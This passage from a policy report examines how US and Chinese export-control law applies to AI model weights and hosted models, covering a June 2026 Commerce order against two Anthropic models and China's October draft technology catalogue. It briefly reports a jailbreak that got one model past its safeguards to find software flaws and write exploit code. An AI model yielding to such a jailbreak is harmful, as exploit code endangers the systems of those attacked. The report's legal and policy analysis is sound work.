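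The proposals would affect a Beijing company unevenly. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators could hardly work inside the company without the Chinese government's consent. A licence requirement under the MONITOR Act could make release in the United States unlawful, but could not stop the company from publishing the weights in China. Protection from American antitrust law would be of little use to it. A staged release, like Z.ai's, would be voluntary.

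MacCarthy would enforce safety reviews through companies that American law can reach. If a model failed its review, platforms such as Hugging Face could not distribute it, and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft could not run it. He would also make compliance a condition of access to the American market. He concedes that foreign hosts and users would remain out of reach without international cooperation, especially with China. Even so, losing American customers would matter to a developer that hoped to sell them hosted access.

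The calculation also shows a weakness in compute thresholds. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 in some of AISI's hacking tests, yet a model of its size could fall below California's threshold. Efficient designs and distillation let developers build more capable models with less compute. The EU can correct for this by designating a model directly. A threshold based on measured ability would be better still, but someone would have to test each model to know whether the rule applied.

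### Whether compulsory testing would entrench large companies

David Sacks and other critics say scrutiny of open-weight models may be regulatory capture, in which established companies use regulation to keep out competitors. According to Axios, they argue that safety rules could make it harder for anyone except the largest companies to release models. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* adds that large companies can absorb months of legal and compliance costs that small developers and research groups can't. It also argues that users will modify a published model within days, so a test of the original could soon be out of date and give false reassurance.

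To address concerns about cost, Anthropic proposes testing only models above a capability threshold and exempting smaller developers. Mishcon de Reya considers this the right structure, but argues that AI laboratories should not set the threshold alone. A bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 offers a precedent, as its duties would apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

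Exempting weaker models would protect most open development, because the models that people download and study most are far below any plausible threshold for dangerous ability. If the exemption were based on revenue, a small company could publish a dangerous model without testing it. An exemption based only on capability is better for safety, since the harm someone can do with a model doesn't depend on its developer's revenue. A small company with a powerful model would then have to pay for the same tests as Google. Thorough testing is expensive, but a company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably also afford to test it.

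A government could reduce the burden by running the tests itself. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that this could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier laboratories. If the tests included a worst-case version of the model, as OpenAI's did for gpt-oss, they would also partly address the objection that users will modify the original.

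Even if testing were free, the delay would still be a drawback. A 30-day review before release would have lengthened Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag by almost half.

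## When does United States law treat a model as an export?

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to order Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner use Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Both were closed models, and Anthropic responded by switching them off for everyone. Export controls generally don't cover weights that anyone can download, because the rules exclude published technology. The government designed that exclusion with scientific research in mind, and a dispute over encryption software in the 1990s tested whether it should also protect code that worries the security agencies.

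### How the export rules work

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover goods, software and technology that have civilian uses but could also help a foreign military. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency within the Commerce Department, administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A company that wants to send something abroad has to answer up to five questions:

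1. Do the regulations apply to the item at all? They don't apply to published technology, for example.
2. Does the company's plan count as an export? Sending an item out of the country in any way counts, including over the internet.
3. Is the item on the Commerce Control List, and does its entry require a licence for that destination?
4. Does the recipient, or the recipient's purpose, make a licence necessary even if the item isn't on the list?
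5. If the company needs a licence, does a standing exception remove the need?

Companies can send unlisted items to most customers in most countries without a licence. However, BIS can require a single company to get a licence for certain exports by sending it a private notice called an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China.

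A foreign engineer who studies a secret chip design in California can go home and use what she learned. The regulations therefore also treat releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". American citizens, permanent residents, and people with asylum or refugee status don't count as foreign persons, but an engineer on a temporary work visa does. A company may therefore need a licence before it can show its designs to one of its own employees. This matters a great deal to AI developers, who employ many foreign researchers.

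### Why published technology is outside the rules

Technology or software counts as published once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. A book in a library, a talk at an open conference and a file on a public website can all qualify. BIS's guidance has long applied the exclusion to technology that the transaction itself makes public, so a scientist doesn't need a licence to publish a new paper abroad.

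Weights that a developer posts online under the MIT licence easily fit this definition. Licences like Meta's, which forbid certain uses, probably fit it too, because the test concerns limits on redistribution. Giving weights only to selected partners is not publication, so an American developer that shared unpublished weights with a few vetted security teams abroad would be exporting them, even though releasing the same weights to everyone would not count as an export.

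A related exclusion covers fundamental research, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and which the researchers have not agreed to keep secret for commercial or security reasons. It applies to technology that arises from such research even before publication, if the researchers intend to publish it. A university can therefore let a foreign student work on a new model without a deemed-export licence for the results. The exclusion doesn't apply if a corporate sponsor can keep the results secret, and it doesn't cover controlled equipment or a sponsor's confidential technology that the student uses.

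The policy behind this exclusion dates from the Cold War. In the early 1980s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was acquiring military technology from American universities, and some wanted to restrict what scientists could share. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 1982 that open research had contributed very little to the problem. In September 1985, President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which made it national policy to leave the products of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. If national security required control of federally funded research, the government was to classify it. Later administrations reaffirmed the directive.

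NSDD-189 gives much stronger protection to a university laboratory that publishes its models than to Anthropic or OpenAI, which keep most of their technical work secret for commercial reasons. It also relies on officials to recognise sensitive research and classify it. That is harder with a large model, because its developer may discover what it can do only after training it, and because a private company usually pays for it.

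### The encryption precedent

The government has tried before to control software that people wanted to publish. In the early 1990s, it treated strong encryption software as a munition, because foreign governments and criminals could use it to hide their messages from American intelligence. President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's rules in late 1996, but the usual exclusion for published material did not apply to encryption software under those rules. People could send a printed book of encryption source code abroad without a licence, but they generally needed one to post the same code on the internet.

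Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a graduate student at Berkeley and sued for the right to publish it. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for him, two to one. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas. The licence requirement was therefore a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it occurs, which courts rarely allow under the First Amendment. The rules also gave officials almost unlimited discretion, without firm deadlines or prompt review by a court. But the full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. It never issued another, so *Bernstein* is not a binding precedent.

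Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for his course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that a court must consider what the code does when it runs, which can strengthen the government's reasons for regulating it. The court sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the export controls were lawful, because the Commerce Department had just relaxed them.

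Under rules introduced in January 2000, people could publish encryption source code online without a licence if they notified the government by email. In 2021 BIS dropped the notification requirement for published code, except code that uses non-standard encryption. BIS still controls some encryption products, and the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that it has done so for decades.

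Supporters of open weights can fairly point out that the government gave up most of its export controls on strong encryption after it had become available abroad and online commerce had come to depend on it. But encryption mostly protects people's data, so its wider use made many computer systems safer, whereas a model that finds and exploits flaws can be used for attack as well as defence. Commerce also withheld the exclusion for published software from encryption by regulation, and it could try to do the same with weights.

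### Are weights speech?

Researchers post, copy and modify weights, and exchange them to check each other's findings, as they do with source code. But no person writes a model's weights, and nobody can read them as an explanation of an idea. This makes them closer to object code, the form of a program that a computer executes and people can barely read. *Junger* protected source code because programmers communicate through it. A court could accept that reasoning and still find that people do not communicate through billions of numbers produced by an automated training process.

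A developer could answer that researchers do learn from weights, by measuring what happens inside a model, and that publishing them is part of publishing the research. It could add that the government once classified weights as technology, which its export rules define as a kind of information. That classification would not settle the constitutional question, because even if weights were speech, the government could argue under *Junger* that it was regulating what they do when someone runs them. This argument would be stronger for a model that can break into networks than for Snuffle.

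Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether model weights are speech, but argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections either way. The Supreme Court set out what such protections require in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. A censor must decide within a short, fixed time, and to keep a film off the screen must go to court and prove that the First Amendment doesn't protect it. The court must then rule promptly.

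If these rules applied to model weights, a developer could publish after a set deadline unless the government had gone to court. A licensing system that let an official block a release by not replying would probably fail this test. Current export law would also be a poor template, because Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the usual procedures for challenging federal agencies in court. The *Freedman* protections would slow the government somewhat, but they would also make a court less likely to strike down the whole system just when the government needed it.

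### The 2025 rule on closed weights

In July 2024 the NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open-weight models or to rule out restrictions in the future. It advised the government to keep monitoring the risks.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Besides restricting chip exports, it put model weights on the Commerce Control List for the first time, under the entry 4E091. The entry covered a model's weights only if they were unpublished and

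training compute > the larger of 10^26 FLOP and the training compute of the most powerful published model

According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), BIS did not believe any existing model met these conditions, but expected the most advanced ones soon might. A company that built a closed model on top of a published one was exempt unless its additional training exceeded 10^25 FLOP or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher.

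BIS would normally have refused applications to export controlled weights. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes an exception for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries. The rule also applied to weights that a foreign company produced abroad in a data centre with chips subject to American export rules.

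BIS left published weights out because of how the government then assessed the balance between their risks and benefits, according to Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer* (2025). The second part of the formula made practical sense because restricting a closed model achieves little if a more capable one is free to download. If a developer had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the rule would automatically have stopped covering every closed model trained with that much compute or less.

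But training compute is as unreliable a measure of danger in this rule as in California's law. The rule could have kept export controls on a closed model's weights even after people could download a model with comparable hacking ability that was trained with less compute.

The rule had little practical effect on weights. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, according to GAO, Congress's auditing agency. On 13 May, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan went further, calling on the government to encourage open-source and open-weight models. It argued that these models help startups, researchers and organisations with sensitive data, and that American ones could become global standards. The plan left the decision to publish a model essentially up to its developer.

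The entry for weights nevertheless stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS formally removed it on 19 November 2026, in a rule mainly about remote access to chips. Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) adds that BIS deleted its definition of "model weights" and its control on weights produced abroad. The Commerce Control List now has no entry specifically for weights, open or closed.

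### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Both had the same underlying abilities, but Fable 5 had safeguards to block hacking tasks and was available to the public, while Anthropic intended Mythos 5 for government bodies and selected companies. Three days later, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report, quotes the letter as requiring Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if Anthropic did not comply.

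According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the order barred Anthropic from sending the models out of the United States, moving them between or within foreign countries, or releasing them to a foreign person inside the United States, including its own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

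Lutnick's stated concern was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald (2026). The immediate cause was a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers reportedly from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had used it to make Fable 5 find software flaws and write code showing how to exploit them.

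*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both accounts of what happened. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak could make Fable 5 work as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the technique was narrow and had revealed a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find.

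More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's view that the government had overstated the threat. The government published no technical evidence that would let outsiders judge the threat for themselves. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that his agency had acted on an evaluation of the risks, and named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. But according to S&P Global (2026), he confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said that no such review was required.

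The order also cut off people who were helping to make the models safer. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that AISI lost access while it was testing them. Rozenshtein warned that excluding Anthropic's foreign staff could keep out some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

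When a customer in Canada uses Claude, the weights stay with Anthropic. The order therefore raised the question of what, if anything, Anthropic exports when Claude answers.

The weights are the easiest part of a model to bring under export law. Rozenshtein considers them the clearest example of technology in a model, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that giving someone access to them is probably a release. However, a control on weights would affect Anthropic's foreign employees but not its customers.

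BIS had previously held that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions to this effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on the agency's website in June. BIS also explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export control to remote access. The bill suggests that BIS does not already have that power.

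The government could reply that distillation lets foreign laboratories acquire some of a hosted model's abilities anyway. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, which the deemed-export rule explicitly excludes even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. Distillation does transfer ability, but it takes a very large number of questions, so limiting suspicious bulk use would address it more directly than banning every foreign user.

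A more promising argument for the government is that some of a model's answers are exports. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and some tools for cyberattacks are on the control list. Working attack code could therefore count as controlled technology when a model sends it to a foreigner. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless (2026) argues more broadly that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern.

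Lutnick's letter did not rely on this argument. It restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone make or use. A ban on all answers, including help with a school essay, would make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

The letter cited two legal powers, and lawyers questioned both:

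| Power | What it allows | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Section 744.22(b) of the regulations | A licence requirement where an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia | The order covered every foreign person, including those in allied countries |
| Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act | Temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security | Members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation process the law requires |

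Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government factual grounds to worry about foreign military intelligence, but calls the order's worldwide reach unprecedented. On the whole, the critics have the better legal argument about ordinary use of a hosted model. The government would have a stronger case if it restricted particular dangerous outputs or particular foreign users.

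### How the order ended

Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Its development team included Canadians working from Canada, who could no longer use the models its product depended on. Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's legal authority and that the models and their answers were arguably informational material, which a separate sanctions law protects.

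On 26 June, Lutnick partly relaxed the order. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 remained restricted. On 30 June, he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that Fable 5 returned with new filters that would block more hacking tasks and, in the short term, send some ordinary programming work to an older model.

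Under the terms described by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, Anthropic committed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. By its account, the new filter stopped the reported jailbreak in more than 99% of cases, and CAISI tested the safeguards and found them very strong. The Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. It set no criteria for doing so and gave Anthropic no right to a hearing.

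Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that Legion dropped its lawsuit once access returned. The case therefore produced no ruling on whether hosted access is an export. The government has continued to threaten restrictions. Kessler told the House committee that developers now know BIS can limit the spread of their models if they don't take part in the voluntary testing scheme.

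Anthropic objected that the order came without a transparent process or clear technical grounds, but it did not object in principle to the government having such a power. Days before the order, Amodei had argued that officials should be able to block a frontier model if independent testing found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism.

### Why the closed models were restricted and open ones were not

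On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), published by Representative Sam Liccardo's office, they asked whether other public models, including open-weight models that remained unrestricted, had the same capability. If Anthropic's account of the jailbreak was right, some other public models did.

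A defender of the order could answer that restricting Mythos 5 still kept some capabilities from foreign intelligence services, because it was more capable overall than any open-weight model in June. That argument became much weaker in November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 in some of AISI's hacking tests. American export law cannot make Moonshot apply for a licence to publish its own model in China.

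Excluding published weights from export controls makes sense, because a licence requirement works only if somebody can withhold the item. That reason is weaker when an American company is about to publish a model, since it can still keep the weights private. Yet the exclusion appears to protect the act of publication too. American export law can therefore interrupt a service whose developer monitors its users, while allowing another American developer to permanently release the weights of an equally capable model.

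| What an American developer does | Position under the export rules in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publishes weights for anyone to download | Outside the rules |
| Sends unpublished weights to a foreign partner | An export, but usually without a licence unless the destination, recipient or use requires one |
| Lets a foreign employee in the United States work with unpublished weights | Probably a deemed export, with the same conditions |
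| Lets foreign customers use a hosted model | Disputed; BIS's older opinions suggest it is not an export, but the June order treated it as one |

BIS could try to stop an American release by sending the developer an "is informed" letter before the weights are published. The developer could argue that publication would take the weights outside the regulations, and no court has decided that question. BIS could also amend the regulations to exclude weights from the published-technology rule, as Commerce did with encryption. It would then have to defend the amendment against a First Amendment challenge and explain what the change would achieve while Chinese developers continued to publish comparable models.

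## How does China combine open source with export control?

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft proposal to require developers to get an export licence before publishing the weights of a leading model. The government would grant this licence almost automatically. American export rules do not cover published weights. The draft would let foreigners keep using hosted Chinese models, whereas the US order to Anthropic in June did not let them keep using Claude.

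### The catalogue of controlled technologies

The draft would amend China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which the two ministries have revised several times since 2001. The catalogue and the regulations around it divide technology into three classes. Nobody may export prohibited technology, and exporters need a licence for restricted technology. They can export everything else without a licence but must register the contract.

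For an ordinary licence to export restricted technology, the commerce ministry has 30 working days to decide whether the exporter may negotiate a deal, then another 15 to decide whether to license the signed contract. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]*, a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the same grounds for banning a technology as for restricting it, including national security, public morality and human health. Officials therefore have wide discretion over whether to ban or restrict a technology.

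China also has a separate licensing system for dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI 企业出海（三）*, a guide from the law firm Han Kun, that the two systems run in parallel and overlap only partly. A model that the catalogue does not control could therefore still need a dual-use licence.

### The talks of summer 2026

Chinese legal scholars proposed limits on open weights before the ministries acted. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a roundtable that a branch of the Supreme People's Court held in May. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed that developers of basic open-source technology should only have to file with a regulator, while frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Under Chen's proposal, developers would in principle not open-source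 anything central to national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wanted to bar publication of any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Huang's rule would probably have prevented Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3.

In early July, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* says the talks began in June and included the state planning agency. According to FDD (2026), a Washington research institute, the proposals covered both closed and open models, with simple licensing for weaker models and closer monitoring for stronger ones. CNAS (2026), another Washington institute, reports that the options went as far as barring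 public release. According to Cheung and Wang, officials also suggested treating the leak or theft of AI technology as a national security offence.

The ministry was also consulting chip companies. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report of 21 July, says the proposals extended to training data and chip designs.

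The companies seem to have influenced the result. Yuyuan Tantian's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a post from a commentary account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, cites two lawyers who took part in the consultations. They said the ministries had revised some of the AI entries since a first version several months earlier and had adopted many of the companies' suggestions. Alibaba and Z.ai both sell hosted access and publish weights, and the October draft restricts both activities much less than the harshest options from July.

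### What the October draft would control

MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the commerce ministry's notice of the draft, is usually called Announcement No. 48. It proposes to add 40 technologies to the catalogue, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The ministry would ban the export of 14 and restrict the other 26, according to its answers to reporters, published in JRJ's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). The main AI entries are:

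| Field | Banned | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities |
| Large models | Models trained on "core data" and then offered as a service | The largest or most capable models, and models trained on "important data" |
| Agents | Agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Agents above set performance levels, such as 60 working at once |
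| Computing | – | Design of advanced AI chips; technology for clusters of more than 10,000 chips |

The ministry says it worries that someone could use hacking tools against critical infrastructure, defence or government systems, and that groups outside any government's control might obtain them.

The post by Yuyuan Tantian lists three thresholds for large models but does not explain how they combine. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which goes through the draft's annex entry by entry, reports that they are alternatives. A model needs a licence if

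training compute ≥ 10^26 FLOP, or parameters ≥ 2 trillion, or capability is in the global top ten

The annex defines the top ten by mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

A model has to meet only one of the thresholds, so the draft would cover models that a compute threshold alone would miss. A model the size of Kimi K3 could stay below 10^26 FLOP but would still exceed the parameter limit. The top-ten test would cover a small, efficient model that performed unusually well.

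The top-ten test has its own weaknesses. Public evaluations mostly measure general ability, so a model could rank fifteenth overall and still be one of the best at hacking. A model's rank also depends on what competitors release. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each released several new models in a month, a Chinese model could drop out of the top ten without becoming less dangerous. The other two limits are fixed, so they would cover more models as training runs grow unless the ministries raise them. The ministries have promised to remove technology from the list once it is no longer advanced.

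The rules on training data apply to models of any size. In Chinese law, "core data" is data that directly concerns national security or vital parts of the economy, while "important data" is a wider class of data that could cause serious harm if leaked. Enforcement would depend largely on the developer's own records.

It is also unclear how officials would classify a general-purpose model that is good at hacking, such as GLM-5.3. If they treated it as technology for generating malicious code, Z.ai could not export it under any licence. If they treated it as a large model or as a tool for finding vulnerabilities, Z.ai could apparently still publish the weights. The ministry did not address this question in its answers to reporters. It probably has specialised tools in mind, since it expects the vast majority of AI technology to remain free to export. But a broader reading would let it stop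 the most dangerous releases.

### What stays free and what gets an automatic licence

A Chinese company could offer even a restricted model to foreign customers through an API, an app or a website. It could also supply lightweight versions that run on a customer's own device. JRJ reports that the ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A foreigner who gets answers from a hosted model receives none of the underlying technology.

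Technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers would also stay outside the controls. Token Runner points out that new open-source releases are not exempt but are listed among the cases for automatic licences.

An automatic licence would also cover joint research that uses foreign resources, work on international standards, having chips manufactured abroad, and running a Chinese company's own data centres abroad. The ministry says companies in these cases will mostly be able to export as soon as they file. It promises further help for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, founded in Shanghai in July.

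### A new model the size of Kimi K3

Suppose that Moonshot trains a new model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of Kimi K3. The model would need a licence because of its size alone. It would probably also pass the capability test, since evaluators placed K3 third among all model families on several benchmarks in July, according to AKE Group's *China* (2026). Moonshot's position under the draft would then depend on what it did with the model:

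| What happens | Position under the draft |
|---|---|
| Moonshot sells the unpublished weights to a company abroad | Ordinary licence |
| Moonshot serves foreign customers from computers in China | No licence |
| Moonshot installs the model in its own cloud abroad | Probably an automatic licence |
| Moonshot publishes the weights for the first time | Automatic licence |
| Someone abroad downloads, alters or hosts the published model | No licence |

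The weights of Kimi K3 have been public since July, so the exclusion for public technology should cover them. It is less clear how the draft would treat a contract about public weights, such as the agreement Moonshot requires from large sellers of access to K3, because the current registration duty covers licensing Chinese technology for use abroad.

This arrangement would be hard to justify if its only aim were to keep dangerous technology away from attackers. A foreign company that buys unpublished weights is a known recipient, and the contract can limit how it uses them. Publishing the same weights gives them to everyone, including the groups the ministry fears, yet requires only an automatic licence.

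The arrangement makes more sense if the catalogue is also meant to protect China's commercial lead. In *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article on the draft in the state newspaper Global Times, the trade scholar Cui Fan argues that revising the catalogue helps prevent others from "cherry-picking" cutting-edge Chinese technology. A private sale could give one foreign rival an advantage that Chinese companies lack, whereas a public release gives Chinese companies the same weights as everyone else and brings the developer attention and customers.

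### Whether the automatic licence is a formality

Since 16 October, one part of the system has required companies to register with the commerce ministry before they export any technology in the draft catalogue. This requirement lasts until the final catalogue takes effect. It covers selling the technology, licensing it for use abroad, and passing control of its owner to a foreign company, including exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October. Exporters must state the technology, its purpose, the recipient, the destination country, and the price. These requirements suit a sale better than an open release, which has no particular recipient and no price.

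DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) quotes a translation of the CCTV-affiliated post in which they "obtained" rights to open-source their models and license them overseas. The Chinese text makes the weaker claim that they completed the registration formalities and then the open-source release and overseas licensing. Registration is not a licence, and foreigners were using DeepSeek's models long before October. MiniMax confirmed its registration to the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October, according to Token Runner.

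Moonshot then published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by its announced deadline of 4 November, so the registration duty did not hold back the largest open-weight model so far.

These releases suggest that the automatic licence would be a formality for most models, but the evidence is limited. All of them took place under the registration duty, which does not require the ministry's approval. They also do not show what would happen to a model that officials did not want published.

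The commerce ministry has used the catalogue before to gain control over a particular deal. In August 2020, while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, the ministries added personalised recommendation technology to the restricted list. ByteDance then needed Beijing's permission to include TikTok's algorithm in a sale. The ministries could also tighten the rules for open weights by moving a type of model to the banned list or by withdrawing automatic licences for open-source releases.

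However, the draft might not add much to the government's power. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the government can already stop a Chinese company from releasing weights, by legal or other means. A filing requirement adds advance notice. Officials would learn about a release while they could still prevent it, and a company that published without filing would be breaking a specific rule. How useful the notice is depends on whether officials have time to examine the model. If a developer can publish the same day it files, the ministry will have a record of the release but little chance to assess it.

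### Lasting support, a balance or a closing door

The ministry presents the draft as routine and says its support for international cooperation has not changed. There is good evidence that China's government has favoured open models. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, describes an industry organised around open development and rapid deployment, with sustained state support. At the World AI Conference on 17 July, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source.

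Cheung and Wang explain this support mainly by China's shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had 5% of America's computing power, which put it about two years behind. Publishing weights lets developers around the world improve Chinese models at their own expense. It also lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to the models, which is valuable while their chips are weaker than Nvidia's. Liang estimates that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

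The other reasons that Cheung and Wang report are weaker. One is that banks, ministries and the armed forces can run an open-weight model offline on secret data. But a developer could give Chinese users the weights privately. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publication changes little for China's security, because few people have enough computing power to use the largest models in a threatening way, and the United States already has better models. But criminals can rent enough computing power for an attack.

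If China catches up in chips, or its developers take the lead, its government will gain less from openness and give away more. Companies may also close their models without a state order. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Chinese media reported in January that Alibaba's technical staff wanted to publish weights in full, while its managers cared more about API revenue. Companies still winning customers abroad have a reason to stay open. A director at Z.ai said the company had to publish weights to enter the American market because Americans would not accept an API from a Chinese company.

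Webster argues that Xi's speech did not settle the matter. The first of its four points was openness, but the second called for awareness of risk and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Xi ended by calling for better protection against loss of control. China's rules on generative AI also give equal weight to development and security. Webster concluded in August that the government wanted both and had not yet decided how to balance them.

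He doubts that political dissent would push the Chinese government towards control, because the state closely monitors online life and the largest models need expensive hardware. He thinks a serious cyber threat to Chinese interests from open models is a more plausible trigger. From the releases up to August, he inferred that officials had not seen DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Developers have since published GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which are better at hacking. Either the government tolerates more cyber risk than cautious observers expected, or it has not fully assessed what these models can do.

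CNAS sees more sign of a change. In July, its researchers argued in *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (The Wire China, 2026) that openness had so far suited both Beijing and the AI industry, but that limits might now be necessary. In October, CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* described the draft as signalling a "potential shift" away from China's long support for open-weight models. The draft does require a licence to publish some weights, and officials considered much harsher measures in the July talks. But a government that wanted to end open release soon would probably not have put it on the list of activities that get automatic licences.

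The draft fits Webster's account best because it keeps open release easy for now, while giving officials notice of each major release and a legal way to tighten the rules later. In light of the July talks, Gradient Flow advised businesses that depend on a Chinese open model to keep a backup provider. It expected the first real sign of a change to be how the major Chinese laboratories released their next models.

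A model that stays closed would be ambiguous evidence, because its developer might simply want to sell access. The terms of the automatic licence would be clearer evidence. If the ministry excluded models above some level of hacking or biological ability, it would be adopting the limit that Huang Li proposed. If every restricted model still qualified, the government would have decided to accept the risk, at least until one of those models caused serious harm in China.

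## What can a government still restrict once comparable weights are public?

A government can stop its own developers from publishing weights, but it can't remove weights that a foreign developer has already published. If the United States banned open release, people could still download Kimi K3.1 Pro. Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that export controls can still reduce the risk, but only at the right chokepoints. Governments can limit developers' access to advanced chips and to the answers of stronger models, which may delay the next open-weight model. Within their jurisdiction, they can also regulate the companies that host or distribute existing models and the organisations that use them.

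### Advanced chips

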